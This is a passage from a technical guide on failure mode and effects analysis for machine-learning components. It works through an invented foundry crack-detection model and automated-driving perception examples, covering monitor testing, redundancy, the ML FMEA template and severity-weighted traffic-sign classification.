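The seventh step is strict because 20 errors are very few. To support a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 errors. The model misses 2% of cracked castings, so the developers would need about 1,450 cracked castings to collect that many errors. For a catch rate of 99%, they would need 299 errors and about 15,000 cracked castings, which is 150 days of production. A more accurate model would lengthen the wait because it would produce fewer errors for testing the monitor. The developers can collect errors faster by deliberately photographing difficult castings, as long as they keep the results for each kind of casting separate and weight them by how common that kind is on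 the line.

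## Tracing effects through the system and ranking criticality

On the casting line, 1.2 cracked castings a day get past both the camera model and its monitor. A cracked casting causes harm later, if no other check stops it and the brake breaks on the road, so the effect and severity columns have to cover that whole path. The path is short in a foundry, but in a self-driving car it runs through several pieces of software, each of which can absorb an error, pass it on or turn it into a different one.

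### From a missed vehicle to a collision

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle, and its camera model misses the vehicle in one image. An analyst can follow the error through five stages:

1. Tracking. The tracker links detections from one image to the next and assumes for a while that a missing vehicle is still there. If it gives up only after several misses in a row, a single miss has no further effect.
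2. Fusion. Other software combines the camera results with those of a second sensor, such as radar. If it accepts a vehicle that only one sensor has detected, the radar can make up for the camera. If it requires both sensors to agree, the camera's misses are enough to lose the vehicle. (Some designs put fusion before tracking.)
3. Planning. With no vehicle in its data, the planning software has no reason to brake.
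4. Action. The car keeps its speed. If the vehicle reappears in the data soon enough, the car can still stop by braking harder.
5. Harm. If it does not, the injuries depend on the speed at impact, and a driver who is paying attention may prevent the collision altogether.

Some errors change form as they pass through the system. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that planning software may use different formulas to predict the movements of cars and trucks. If the model mistakes a car for a truck, the software then predicts the wrong position for it a few seconds ahead. The FMEA row should describe the effect as a wrong predicted position, because that is what the autonomous vehicle reacts to.

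The last two stages depend on the situation at least as much as on the error. Many teams rate the worst credible effect, which gives every missed vehicle a severity of 10, so the severity column no longer helps to rank the rows. It is better to split a row when its effects differ, for instance into "misses a stopped vehicle on a motorway" and "misses a stopped vehicle while parking". If one of the situations is rare, the frequency estimate should reflect that, and the severity should stay the same.

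### Correct outputs that cause harm

Tracing usually starts from a wrong output, but a correct one can also lead to harm. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, therefore classify a component's outputs by their contribution to a hazard. They ask whether the developers could have expected the output from the requirements and from validation, and whether it was accurate. This gives four modes:

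| Hazard contribution mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance to an old lane marking that no longer applies, and leaves its lane |
| Expected with error | A car places the edge of the lane too far away and drifts across it |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a head-on collision, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
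| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, although the detector did well in validation |

An output's accuracy does not determine whether it is safe, because accuracy and safety have different limits. Suppose a distance estimate counts as accurate if it is within 10 cm and meets its requirement if it is within 30 cm. An estimate that is off by 20 cm is inaccurate but meets the requirement, yet in a narrow lane it might be unsafe because the error could already put a wheel over the line.

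Not every failure mode contributes to a hazard (a false alarm on the casting line only wastes a casting), and a component can contribute to a hazard without failing. Smith and colleagues want analysts to use their hazard contribution modes alongside FMEA. Developers can largely prevent the expected ones through better data, training objectives and tests, but must rely more on runtime monitors and backup systems for the unexpected ones.

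The first example in the table is open to dispute. If the function had been worded as "measure the distance to the marking that currently applies", the output would have been wrong, and an ordinary FMEA would have had a row for it. So the accurate modes are most useful for checking how the team has worded the function. On the casting line, the model may correctly output "not cracked" for a casting with a hollow beneath its surface. The brake can still break, but a worksheet derived from "remove cracked castings" has no row for that failure.

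### Working back from a hazardous behaviour

Tracing every possible error forwards takes a lot of work, and most errors cause no harm. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) instead work backwards from harm. They build on ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by an inadequate function even though nothing has broken. STEAM is their model of errors and failures, and MoSAFE is the analysis method that uses it.

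STEAM describes errors as sequences over time. A hazardous behaviour pattern states how long or how strongly the vehicle must deviate from its intended behaviour to become dangerous. A hazardous error pattern does the same for the output of one module, which extends the earlier idea of misperception patterns from perception to the rest of the software. STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two effects:

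| Condition | Changes the camera image | Changes whether the behaviour causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the lane ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of that vehicle | Yes | No |
| Friction of the road | No | Yes |

In a worksheet, colour would go in the cause column and friction in the effect column. Two drives could produce the same images and misses, but only the one on the more slippery road would end in a collision.

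MoSAFE applies this to speed control. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres away. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short of the vehicle. This takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s² if it has to.

The first step is to find out how much braking the car can lose. Czarnecki and Kuwajima interrupt the braking in a mathematical model and calculate the speed at impact. They then convert the speed into the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries):

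| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The table assumes that the interruption comes at the worst moment, so it often overstates the danger. In one example, two gaps totaling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, which is only S1. A single 2.39-second gap at the worst moment has the same result.

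The second step is to work backwards through the software, one module at a time, to find which inputs could have produced the behaviour. The planner stops braking in exactly the frames where the tracker reports no vehicle, so the dangerous pattern is the same for both. The tracker can compensate for some of the detector's misses and never adds any. In the worst case it compensates for none, because the detector misses the vehicle from the start and there is no track to continue. A collision is therefore possible only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames.

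The backward reasoning ends at the detector because nobody can work out which images would make a neural network miss a vehicle 19 times. Instead, developers use test data to estimate the probability of this pattern separately for different vehicles, roads and weather, and compare the result with the limit derived from the car's safety target.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on complete driving software in a detailed simulator. For this car, the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row were safe. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused one in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The prediction was too cautious mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap. By the rule of three, the 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

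Other errors can last for the whole approach with almost no effect. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because the planner keeps recalculating the braking it needs. A severity rating for "braking error" would have to cover both this and the missed frames. A better row would describe the hazardous pattern derived from the simulation, "detector misses the stopped vehicle in 24 or more of 56 frames".

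The backward step requires modules between the detector and the brakes whose inputs and outputs engineers can interpret. It does not apply to driving systems made mainly of neural networks, because the values these networks pass to one another have no meaning an engineer could specify.

### Quiet traffic masks failures

Many errors cause no harm because nothing dangerous is happening when they occur. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City, University of London and Intel, presents a probabilistic model of this. The simulated car drives in ordinary traffic until a hazard arises. It then recognises the hazard, recognises it late or overlooks it, and each of these can end in an accident or pass without consequences.

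The researchers identified hazards in drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as hazardous if a collision could occur within five seconds if the car in front slowed down and the car behind sped up. On average, hazards lasted about 4 seconds and were about 18 seconds apart, so if perception failed at random moments, roughly four out of five failures would fall between hazards.

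The probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving is almost 2% if the car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, and about 8% if it overlooks 5. At the lower rate, the car would overlook a hazard about once every 60 hours but have an accident only about once in 500,000 hours. Popov and colleagues took one severe accident in 100,000 hours as the performance of a human driver, so perception can fail far more often than would be acceptable for the whole car.

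Most of that difference comes from the researchers' assumption, made without data, that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident about once in 10,000 cases. Only a small part comes from the traffic recordings. An older calculation by Oboril and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues report, is much stricter. For a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, it allows perception to miss objects 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, five times the target. A team that wants to claim more than this needs evidence of how often an overlooked hazard is harmless.

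Masking is also weaker if perception fails more often in hazardous traffic than in quiet traffic. Popov and colleagues mention this possibility and add that the hazards a car overlooks may differ in kind from those it recognises. Their model used the same accident probability however long the car overlooked a hazard, so the lack of a visible effect from that duration is little evidence that it doesn't matter. In the braking simulations, by contrast, missing four more frames increased the share of runs with a collision from 0% to 100%.

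The model is more useful for studying what happens after the car has recognised a hazard. If its safety mechanisms then fail in only one case in a million, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours still exceeds 80%, because the car encounters about 1.5 million hazards in that time. A worksheet that lists only perception errors, with no row for a wrong response to a correct perception, could miss the larger risk.

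### Two checks that miss the same cracks

The foundry has one more safeguard. Before shipping, a machine seals each remaining casting, fills it with compressed air and measures whether the pressure drops. This pressure test catches 95% of castings with open cracks but only 30% of those with hairline cracks, which leak very little. The daily figures are:

| | Open cracks | Hairline cracks | All cracks |
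|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked castings made | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Missed by the model | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Missed by the monitor too | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Missed by all three checks | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

If the foundry assumed that the camera and the pressure test fail independently, it would expect to ship about one cracked casting a week, when it would actually ship five. The test catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of all cracked castings, so under that assumption 1.2 × 0.115 ≈ 0.14 would escape each day.

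The pressure test's 88.5% detection rate is for all cracked castings, but the camera has already removed nearly all the cracks that the test is good at finding. Hairline cracks make up a tenth of all cracks but five sixths of those the camera misses. Of the 1.2 cracked castings that reach the pressure test undetected, the test catches 0.49, or 41%.

After the switch to the new alloy, hairline cracks make up 40% of the total, and about 0.13 castings with open cracks and 4.0 with hairline cracks reach the test each day. About 2.8 of these escape detection, four times as many as before.

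Even 0.71 may be too low, because the calculation still assumes independence within each kind of crack, and the narrowest hairline cracks are probably the hardest for both the camera and the pressure test to find. The best evidence would come from pressure-testing the 12 cracked castings that got past both the model and the monitor in the developers' test, although 12 castings can give only a rough figure.

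### α and β depend on the inputs

For a hardware part, engineers normally treat two terms of the criticality formula C = β · α · λ · t as constants: α, the share of failures that take a certain form, and β, the probability that such a failure leads to the loss. For the casting model, both follow from the mix of cracks. Here the loss is that a cracked casting leaves the factory, and λ · t is the number of cracks that the model misses in a day:

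| | Old alloy | New alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per day (λ · t) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| α for hairline cracks | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| β for hairline cracks | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| β for open cracks | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β for all cracks together | 0.36 | 0.56 |

For hairline cracks under the old alloy, C = 0.64 × 0.55 × 2.0 = 0.70, as in the daily figures. A team with a single row for all cracks would have to change both λ and β after the switch, and would probably forget β. With separate rows, β stays the same for each kind of crack, and only the number of misses needs updating. But if the cracks became narrower, β for hairline cracks would rise too.

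This β ends at the factory gate. To rank the row by deaths or injuries, the team would have to multiply by the probability that a cracked brake breaks and hurts someone, which the foundry can rarely measure. Yu and colleagues write out the corresponding chain for a car:

risk = Σ P(error) · P(dangerous situation | error) · P(no control | situation) · P(harm | no control)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over the different errors. Together, the last three factors serve the same purpose as β. Each is conditional on what came before it, so the overall probability of a dangerous situation would be too low if the detector fails mostly in dense traffic, where such situations are more common.

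### What a redundancy claim needs

Yu and colleagues add up the risks of different errors as if no two could occur together, which is cautious because it counts any overlap twice. Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards, however, is cautious only if they tend to miss different things. If they miss the same things, the product can be far too low, as in the casting line example.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem for a car with two sensors. Engineers often analyze such cases with a fault tree, a diagram that combines basic events into a system failure and treats those events as independent. But in this example dense traffic disturbs both sensors, the first by hiding objects behind other vehicles and the second directly. A causal Bayesian network can represent this shared cause because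 one condition can affect several parts of the network.

The data are invented, though the researchers tried to make them realistic. When traffic is dense and other vehicles largely hide the object, the first sensor misses about four times as many objects as in light traffic with a clear view, the second misses about eight times as many, and the combined system misses 32 times as many.

On average, the damage is small. According to the probabilities that Gansch and colleagues list, both sensors miss the same object in about 1.9 of 10,000 cases, and multiplying their separate miss rates gives 1.8. The error is about 6%, compared with a factor of five on the casting line, where the kind of crack matters a great deal to all the checks. So a shared cause does not automatically ruin a redundancy claim, but the team cannot tell how much it matters without measuring it. In practice, a claim that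 a second safeguard backs up a model needs three figures:

- the catch rate of the second safeguard on errors that the model has really made
- the same rate for each kind of input that makes the model's work harder
- the share of each kind in use, with a date, because the combined rate changes with it

If the first figure is missing, the team should at least avoid using the average. For the casting line, a cautious calculation would use the 30% figure for hairline cracks throughout, which gives 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 escapes a day. This estimate is slightly too high, but the one that assumes independence is far too low.

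### Ranking the rows

With the invented scales for occurrence and detection, and the measured rates rather than the lower ends of their intervals, the two rows for missed cracks look like this after all three checks:

| Row | S | O | D | RPN | Escapes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cracks | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Hairline cracks | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 | 0.70 |
| Hairline cracks, if the team assumes independence | 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 | 0.12 |

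The order is right in either case, but assuming independence could rank the hairline row below others in the worksheet that deserve less attention. The RPN also understates the gap between the two kinds of crack. It is about three times as high for hairline cracks, but 70 times as many of them escape.

After the switch to the new alloy, the model misses 4.4 hairline cracks a day instead of 1.1. Both figures fall within the band for O = 4, and D is still 7, so the RPN stays at 280 while escapes rise from 0.7 to 2.8 a day. For rows with the same severity, it is better to rank by the number of escapes than by RPN.

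A ranking of causes can also mislead if the causes occur together. In the example by Gansch and colleagues, the combined system misses 2.49 times as many objects overall as it does when nothing hides the object. The factor for distant objects is 2.31, so solving the problem of hidden objects seems more useful. But objects are often hidden because traffic is dense, and dense traffic would still disturb the second sensor even if engineers solved that problem. Allowing for this lowers the factor for hidden objects to 1.97, which ranks them below distant ones.

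## Process FMEA of data collection, training and release

The item in the casting line worksheet is the camera model. Several of the causes it lists, such as too few photographs of oily castings, arose months before anyone installed the camera. In a process FMEA, each row starts from a development step, such as labelling photographs, and the failure mode is a way of doing that step badly.

The two worksheets describe the same chain of events, shifted by one position:

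| Event | Process FMEA | FMEA of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sets a target for oily castings | Cause | Not listed |
| The team photographs only 40 of them | Failure mode | Cause |
| The model misses cracks under oil | Effect | Failure mode |
| A cracked casting stays on the line | Further effect | Effect |

The team can therefore easily check for gaps. If a cause in the model's worksheet arises during development but has no matching failure mode in the process worksheet, probably nobody is responsible for preventing it.

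The process analysed here is how the model is made. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, by contrast, analyses a clinic's workflow in which a finished model is one step. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) came closer, applying FMEA with automotive rating scales at three points in the development of text-to-image systems. The most detailed template is the ML FMEA, from the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

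### The eleven steps of the ML FMEA

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, divide development into eleven steps:

1. Collect data requests: decide which data the model needs.
2. Collect data: gather them from sensors, databases or users.
3. Ingest data: bring the data from all sources into one store.
4. Validate data: check that they are complete and usable.
5. Preprocess data: clean and rescale them for training.
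6. Train model: choose an algorithm and fit the model.
7. Tune model: adjust settings such as the learning rate.
8. Analyze model: study its performance and its errors.
9. Deploy model: move it to the hardware on which it will run.
10. Validate model: test it on data it has not seen.
11. Analyze model feedback: follow its performance in use.

Guide words help the team think of failures at each step. The published example rows use "Missing", "Incorrect" and "Too little". For photographs of castings, the team might use these to list unlabelled photographs, mislabelled photographs, and too few photographs from one mould.

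Most columns are those of an ordinary process FMEA. Schmitt and colleagues adapted four of them (step, failure mode, cause and control) and filled them in beforehand. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* in 2025, they said that every cause has at least one control and some have five or more. The team adds the ratings, taking severity from the FMEA of the whole system. Four of the listed failures show how the rows work:

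| Step | Failure | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Request comes late or takes too long | Model learns from outdated data, such as last season's | Limits on season, place and time of day in the request |
| Validate data | Invalid or corrupt records get through | Model learns from wrong values | Software that checks each record against a fixed structure |
| Deploy model | Team has no way back to an earlier version | Faults are hard to deal with after release | Rollback to a known release |
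| Validate model | Test data depend on, or derive from, other data | Model looks more reliable than it is | Separately collected test data |

The last row is a form of data leakage, which deprives the team of the evidence on which it would base its occurrence rating.

### Where the template needs correcting

Some of the controls that Schmitt and colleagues recommend would leave the failure in place. For incorrect scaling, they recommend automated feature engineering, in which software calculates new inputs from the existing ones. If the existing inputs are on the wrong scale, the new ones can inherit the error. Comparing each input's range in training with its range in use would be better. For a wrong choice of algorithm, they recommend automatic tuning, which would optimize the algorithm's settings but not replace it. For delays in ingestion, they recommend data-quality checks, but complete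 and accurate data from last year could pass them.

Schmitt and colleagues already improved on one of these in their slides presenting the paper. For a wrong algorithm, they suggest clarifying the problem, documenting the data, and comparing several models by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

Cross-validation also appears as the control for overfitting. It can reveal overfitting but does not prevent it, so it should improve the detection rating but not the occurrence rating. The template has one column for both prevention and detection controls, and teams would benefit from splitting it.

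The template also mixes up causes and failure modes. "Poor handling of missing values" is a failure in the paper's text but a cause in the template, where the failure mode is "insufficient data preprocessing". The template assigns incorrect scaling to the same failure mode, although dividing by the wrong number is a preprocessing error rather than a lack of preprocessing. Under "Validate model", the paper lists overfitting, which arises in training. Validation fails only if it does not detect the overfitting. A failure mode in a process FMEA should complete the sentence "In this step, the team …", as in "divided the pixel values by the wrong number".

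Schmitt and colleagues offer no evidence in their 2025 paper that the template helps a team find faults it would otherwise have missed. They left a demonstration to future work, and by the time of the online event Torc had been trying the method on one of its own models for several months. They do claim that a completed template can support the argument that a team worked with the "highest level of rigor". At the event, however, co-author Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland said that in his opinion the team has to define the required rigour at system level and the FMEA does not supply it. Seifert's position is sounder, because a worksheet can list a control for every cause even if none of them is strong enough.

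### What the 2026 paper adds

Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, report on the method's use in practice. According to the abstract, they add two steps:

- "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.
- A new "Step 5" constructs the ground truth, meaning the answers that the model should learn, or the reward signals for a model that learns from rewards.

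Both additions fill gaps. The original eleven steps had no labelling step between preprocessing and training. Without a hazard analysis, the team has no basis for rating severity, because the same wrong label can lead to a scrapped casting or a broken brake.

According to the abstract, applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot illustrate the new steps, and severity, occurrence and detection criteria tailored to machine learning resolve ambiguities in the traditional ones. The abstract does not include the criteria or measured results from the two applications.

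Occurrence shows why the traditional criteria are awkward. A factory makes thousands of welds and can count the bad ones, but a team may build only ten data sets in several years. One faulty data set in ten would get an occurrence rating of 10 on the foundry's scale. Even ten good ones would be compatible with a fault rate of up to 26%, so the record could not justify a low rating either. One way out is to rate the controls. The foundry could use this invented scale for its process FMEA:

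| Rating | Occurrence: what prevents the fault | Detection: what would reveal it before release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 | A written instruction | Review by a colleague |
| 2 | Software that blocks the next step | Independent test with a pass limit |

### What the standards ask for

Teams usually show an assessor a process FMEA because of one of two documents. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As the testing company Nemko points out, it is a technical report, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Schmitt and colleagues found that its methods include an FMEA "at the process level", but that it gives little explanation of how to do one. At the online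 event, one of the authors said that a team following the report looks at three stages of the AI system, considers six properties, selects methods such as FMEA, and then checks the results against criteria.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning. UL Solutions, which sells training on it, says it covers safety requirements, data, safety analysis, assurance arguments, measures after deployment and confidence in software tools. A process FMEA can provide analyses that show good engineering practice throughout development, which Schmitt and colleagues read PAS 8800 as requiring.

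Both documents are still in their first editions, but replacements are being prepared. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, is due to follow TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the specification's first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has since registered a vocabulary part for a planned ISO 8800 series.

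An assessor can use the worksheet to check that the team has considered every step, that somebody is responsible for each action, and that records show the controls in operation. The worksheet also helps after a failure on the road. Torc gives the example of an analysis that recommends more training data when the fault was systematic labelling errors. More data with the same errors would not help, and going back through the steps can reveal the labelling problem. But one author, speaking as a safety assessor at the online event, said he would not be happy with a process FMEA from a team that had skipped the hazard analysis.

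### One row in full: labels from the wrong plant

Suppose the foundry's owner opens a second plant, B, where coarser sand in the moulds leaves a rougher surface. The developers labelled 20,000 photographs for the model, all of them from plant A. The row below is constructed, like the rest of the casting example:

| Column | Before | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Label photographs | Same |
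| Failure mode | Team labels no castings from plant B | Same |
| Cause | Photographs come from the archive, and only plant A had a camera | Same |
| Effect on the model | It misses 8% of cracked castings at plant B, compared with 2% at plant A | Same |
| Effect on the product | Cracked brake castings leave plant B | Same |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Prevention control | Instruction to "use a representative sample" | Training software that refuses to start unless a fifth of the photographs come from plant B |
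| Occurrence | 6 | 2 |
| Detection control | Test on castings from plant A | Test on 500 cracked castings from plant B, with at most 15 misses |
| Detection | 10 | 2 |
| RPN | 600 | 40 |

The old test gets a 10 because testing castings from plant A, however many, cannot show how well the model performs at plant B.

The new ratings need evidence. To check the block, a developer removes plant B's photographs from a copy of the data and confirms that training does not start. Whether the labels help is harder to establish. Plant B installs a camera but continues for now to run a magnetic-particle test on every casting, so each photograph comes with a reliable label. The developers replace 4,000 of the photographs from plant A with 4,000 from plant B and train a new model. Because the total is still 20,000, any improvement cannot come simply from more data. Both models then judge 500 cracked castings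 from plant B that neither saw in training:

| | New model catches the crack | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches the crack | 457 | 3 |
| Old model misses it | 31 | 9 |

The miss rate falls from 40 in 500 (8%) to 12 in 500 (2.4%). The models disagree on 34 castings, and the new one is right on 31 of them. If the two models were equally good, each of the 34 would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 31 to 3 would then be:

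p = 2 · Σ C(34, i) / 2³⁴, summed from i = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.0000008

The random choice of castings therefore probably doesn't explain the result. But training also starts from random values, so the developers should train several models on each set of photographs before they attribute the result to the labels. They should also rerun the test for plant A, which now contributes fewer photographs.

The limit of 15 misses also needs checking. A model that misses 8% of cracks would pass less than once in 10,000 tests, and one that misses 5% would pass about 2% of the time. However, a model as good as the new one would fail about 15% of the time. These figures assume independent results, so the team should collect the 500 castings over several weeks and from many moulds.

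### Retraining and other changes

Schmitt and colleagues recommend regular retraining to keep the model up to date. They also advise against on-line learning, in which a model keeps changing during use, because nobody has tested the changed version. The two recommendations are compatible as long as every retrained model passes the same tests as the first one. The process FMEA therefore continues after the first release, because retraining repeats the steps and can undo what the controls achieved.

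The team can decide in advance what each kind of change reopens. For the foundry, the list might be:

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| More photographs | Check each plant's share, look for overlap with the test data, retrain and run all tests |
| New labelling rule | Relabel the old photographs and the test data, then retrain and run all tests |
| New camera | Start again from the data requests |
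| New computer chip | Deploy again and test both answers and speed on the chip |
| New alloy, same model | Test each kind of crack again and update the ratings |

In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) illustrate the camera row with a model trained on simulated 1080p images. They write that it will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 × 600 pixels.

Retraining also needs its own rows in the FMEA table. For example, the developers might release a new model with the runtime monitor's old threshold because they store the threshold separately from the model. The monitor could then let more wrong answers through, even though the model had passed its tests. A suitable control is a single release package containing the model, the preprocessing code, the threshold, and the versions of the training and test data. The release software should reject the package if the monitor's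 test results come from a different version of the model.

Rolling back to a known release also brings back its limitations, which Schmitt and colleagues accept if the team has ways of dealing with them. If the foundry rolled back to the model from before the new labels, plant B would again miss about eight cracked castings a day instead of two or three. The plant's fallback should instead be the magnetic-particle test on every casting until the developers have fixed the new model.

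### From a sound process to a safe model

Torc assumes that a quality process will produce a quality model. In welding, engineers can justify this assumption by varying the current, cutting the welds open and finding the range that gives strong ones. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting a model's answer on every input from the steps used to develop it. The foundry could carry out every step correctly and still have a model that misses hairline cracks too narrow for the camera.

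Li and colleagues warn that a model can do well in testing and still fail in rare situations or with a degraded sensor. Torc therefore wants a safety argument to include both an account of the process and results from simulation, closed courses and public roads. At the online event, Seifert gave the example of a safety goal with a limit of 10 failures per billion hours, from which the team would have to derive performance targets for the model. By the rule of three, even with a complete worksheet, showing through driving alone that the system met this limit would take 300 million hours without a failure.

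If the test result is bad, such as 40 misses in 500 at plant B, the team should go by that result, however sound and well documented the process looks. A good result from a careless process is harder to judge, because the carelessness may have affected the test too, for instance by letting test photographs into the training data. The team then has to repeat the test on new castings before it can rely on the result.

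## Worked examples: perception in automated driving

An accuracy score counts every misread road sign as one error, whether the car then brakes needlessly or drives into a junction without stopping. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that the usual measures for detectors also neglect how severe different misclassifications are. An FMEA can account for severity if the team rates each kind of misclassification separately.

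### Pairs of classes as failure modes

Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019) proposed classification FMEA (CFMEA) in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a classification-specific tool for finding failure modes and risk levels in a car's perception models. Each failure mode in CFMEA pairs an object's true class with the class that the model outputs.

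A model with n classes has n(n − 1) such pairs. The casting model has two classes, so it has two failure modes, the missed crack and the false alarm. A model for 43 kinds of road sign has 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs. The order within a pair matters because a car that reads a limit of 30 as 80 may speed, while one that reads 80 as 30 may brake hard on a fast road. The team can add "nothing there" as a class to include missed objects and false detections.

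For a fixed set of classes, this list of pairs covers every possible misclassification, whereas the published catalogues are not complete in this way. It leaves out late answers, wrong positions and signs for which the model has no class. Each pair also describes only a single output, and some errors become dangerous only when they persist. For those, Salay and colleagues later used hazardous patterns of missed frames.

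### A worksheet for traffic signs

A more recent analysis uses the pairs to change the design. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) includes a worksheet with eight failure modes. The first is that the system reads a sign of category A as category B. Others include no output, a late output and a late wake-up signal. The worksheet also lists "hardware failure" and "cybersecurity breaches", which are causes rather than failure modes, and "misclassification due to adversarial samples", which is the first failure mode with an attacker as the cause.

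Gao and colleagues concentrated on the first failure mode and split it into pairs. They gave each pair a severity level themselves:

- Level 0, no safety risk: a pedestrian crossing read as a school crossing. It scores 0.
- Level 1, minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident. It scores 1.
- Level 2, a possible serious accident: a limit of 30 read as 80. It scores 10.

The probability comes from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model gave each answer for each true class. They left out the detection rating because the system works in real time. The risk of a pair is therefore

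R = P × S

where P is the number of test images with that confusion divided by the number of all test images. Suppose a model reads 30 as 80 on 4 of 6,315 images (an invented count). Then P = 4 / 6,315 ≈ 0.00063, S = 10 and R ≈ 0.0063. The sum over all pairs is the model's risk score.

Gao and colleagues calculated this score for three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on a public collection of German traffic signs. The networks date from 2012, 2014 and 2019, so their error counts are history and give no idea of how well a current car reads signs. The use of the ratings is still instructive. Each network produces a probability for every class, and the system adds up the three sets of probabilities and picks the class with the highest total. Gao and colleagues weighted each network by the inverse of its risk score, which gave EfficientNetB0 a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and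 AlexNet 0.126. They set the weights on one half of the 12,630 test images and tested the system on the other half:

| System | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, the best single network | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Three networks with equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Three networks with weights from the FMEA | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

Severe errors fell from 17 with EfficientNetB0 to 11 with the weighted system, but half of that gain came from combining the networks, which requires no FMEA. The counts are also small, so the difference could be due to chance. If the weighted system avoided six of EfficientNetB0's severe errors and made no new ones, two equally good systems would differ this much about 3% of the time. If the two systems had no severe errors in common, equally good systems would differ this much about 34% of the time. When Gao and colleagues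 drew new halves for a later experiment, AlexNet made 33 severe errors instead of 45.

They also tried weighted voting on the class alone, with one vote per network. EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so the other two networks can never outvote it and the result always matches its own. The published accuracy of 97.13% is probably a slip, since it should equal EfficientNetB0's 98.13%.

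### How much depends on the severity levels

The score of 10 for a severe error is a choice, but the weighted system beats EfficientNetB0 whatever the score, because it makes fewer severe errors and fewer minor ones. The system with equal weights makes 3 fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 but 20 more minor ones, so it is better only if a severe error counts at least 6.7 times as much as a minor one.

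The assignment of pairs to levels is the weaker point. For the German signs, Gao and colleagues put a stop sign misread as "go right" at level 0, meaning no safety risk. For a second collection, of Arabic signs, they put a stop sign misread as "front or right" at level 1. A car that turns right without stopping can hit a cyclist, so level 0 is hard to defend. About 74 of EfficientNetB0's 118 errors were at level 0, so they added nothing to its risk score. Moving seven of them to level 2 would raise the score by more than a third.

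The harm depends on the rest of the car and the situation as well as on the pair, as *Between environmental perception and decision-making* also stresses. For example, a car that checks signs against a map of speed limits might ignore the false 80. The team should therefore write its assumptions about the rest of the car next to the severity rating.

P still needs weighting by the operational profile, and it does not cover attacks. Gao and colleagues therefore also altered the images slightly to mislead the networks. A one-step attack raised EfficientNetB0's severe errors from 16 to 22, and an attack in ten small steps raised them to 118. *AdvFMEA*, a method for networks that estimate distance from a single camera image, includes attacks in the rating and replaces the usual RPN with one built from factors such as the size of the depth error and the persistence of the attack.

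### Faults in the camera

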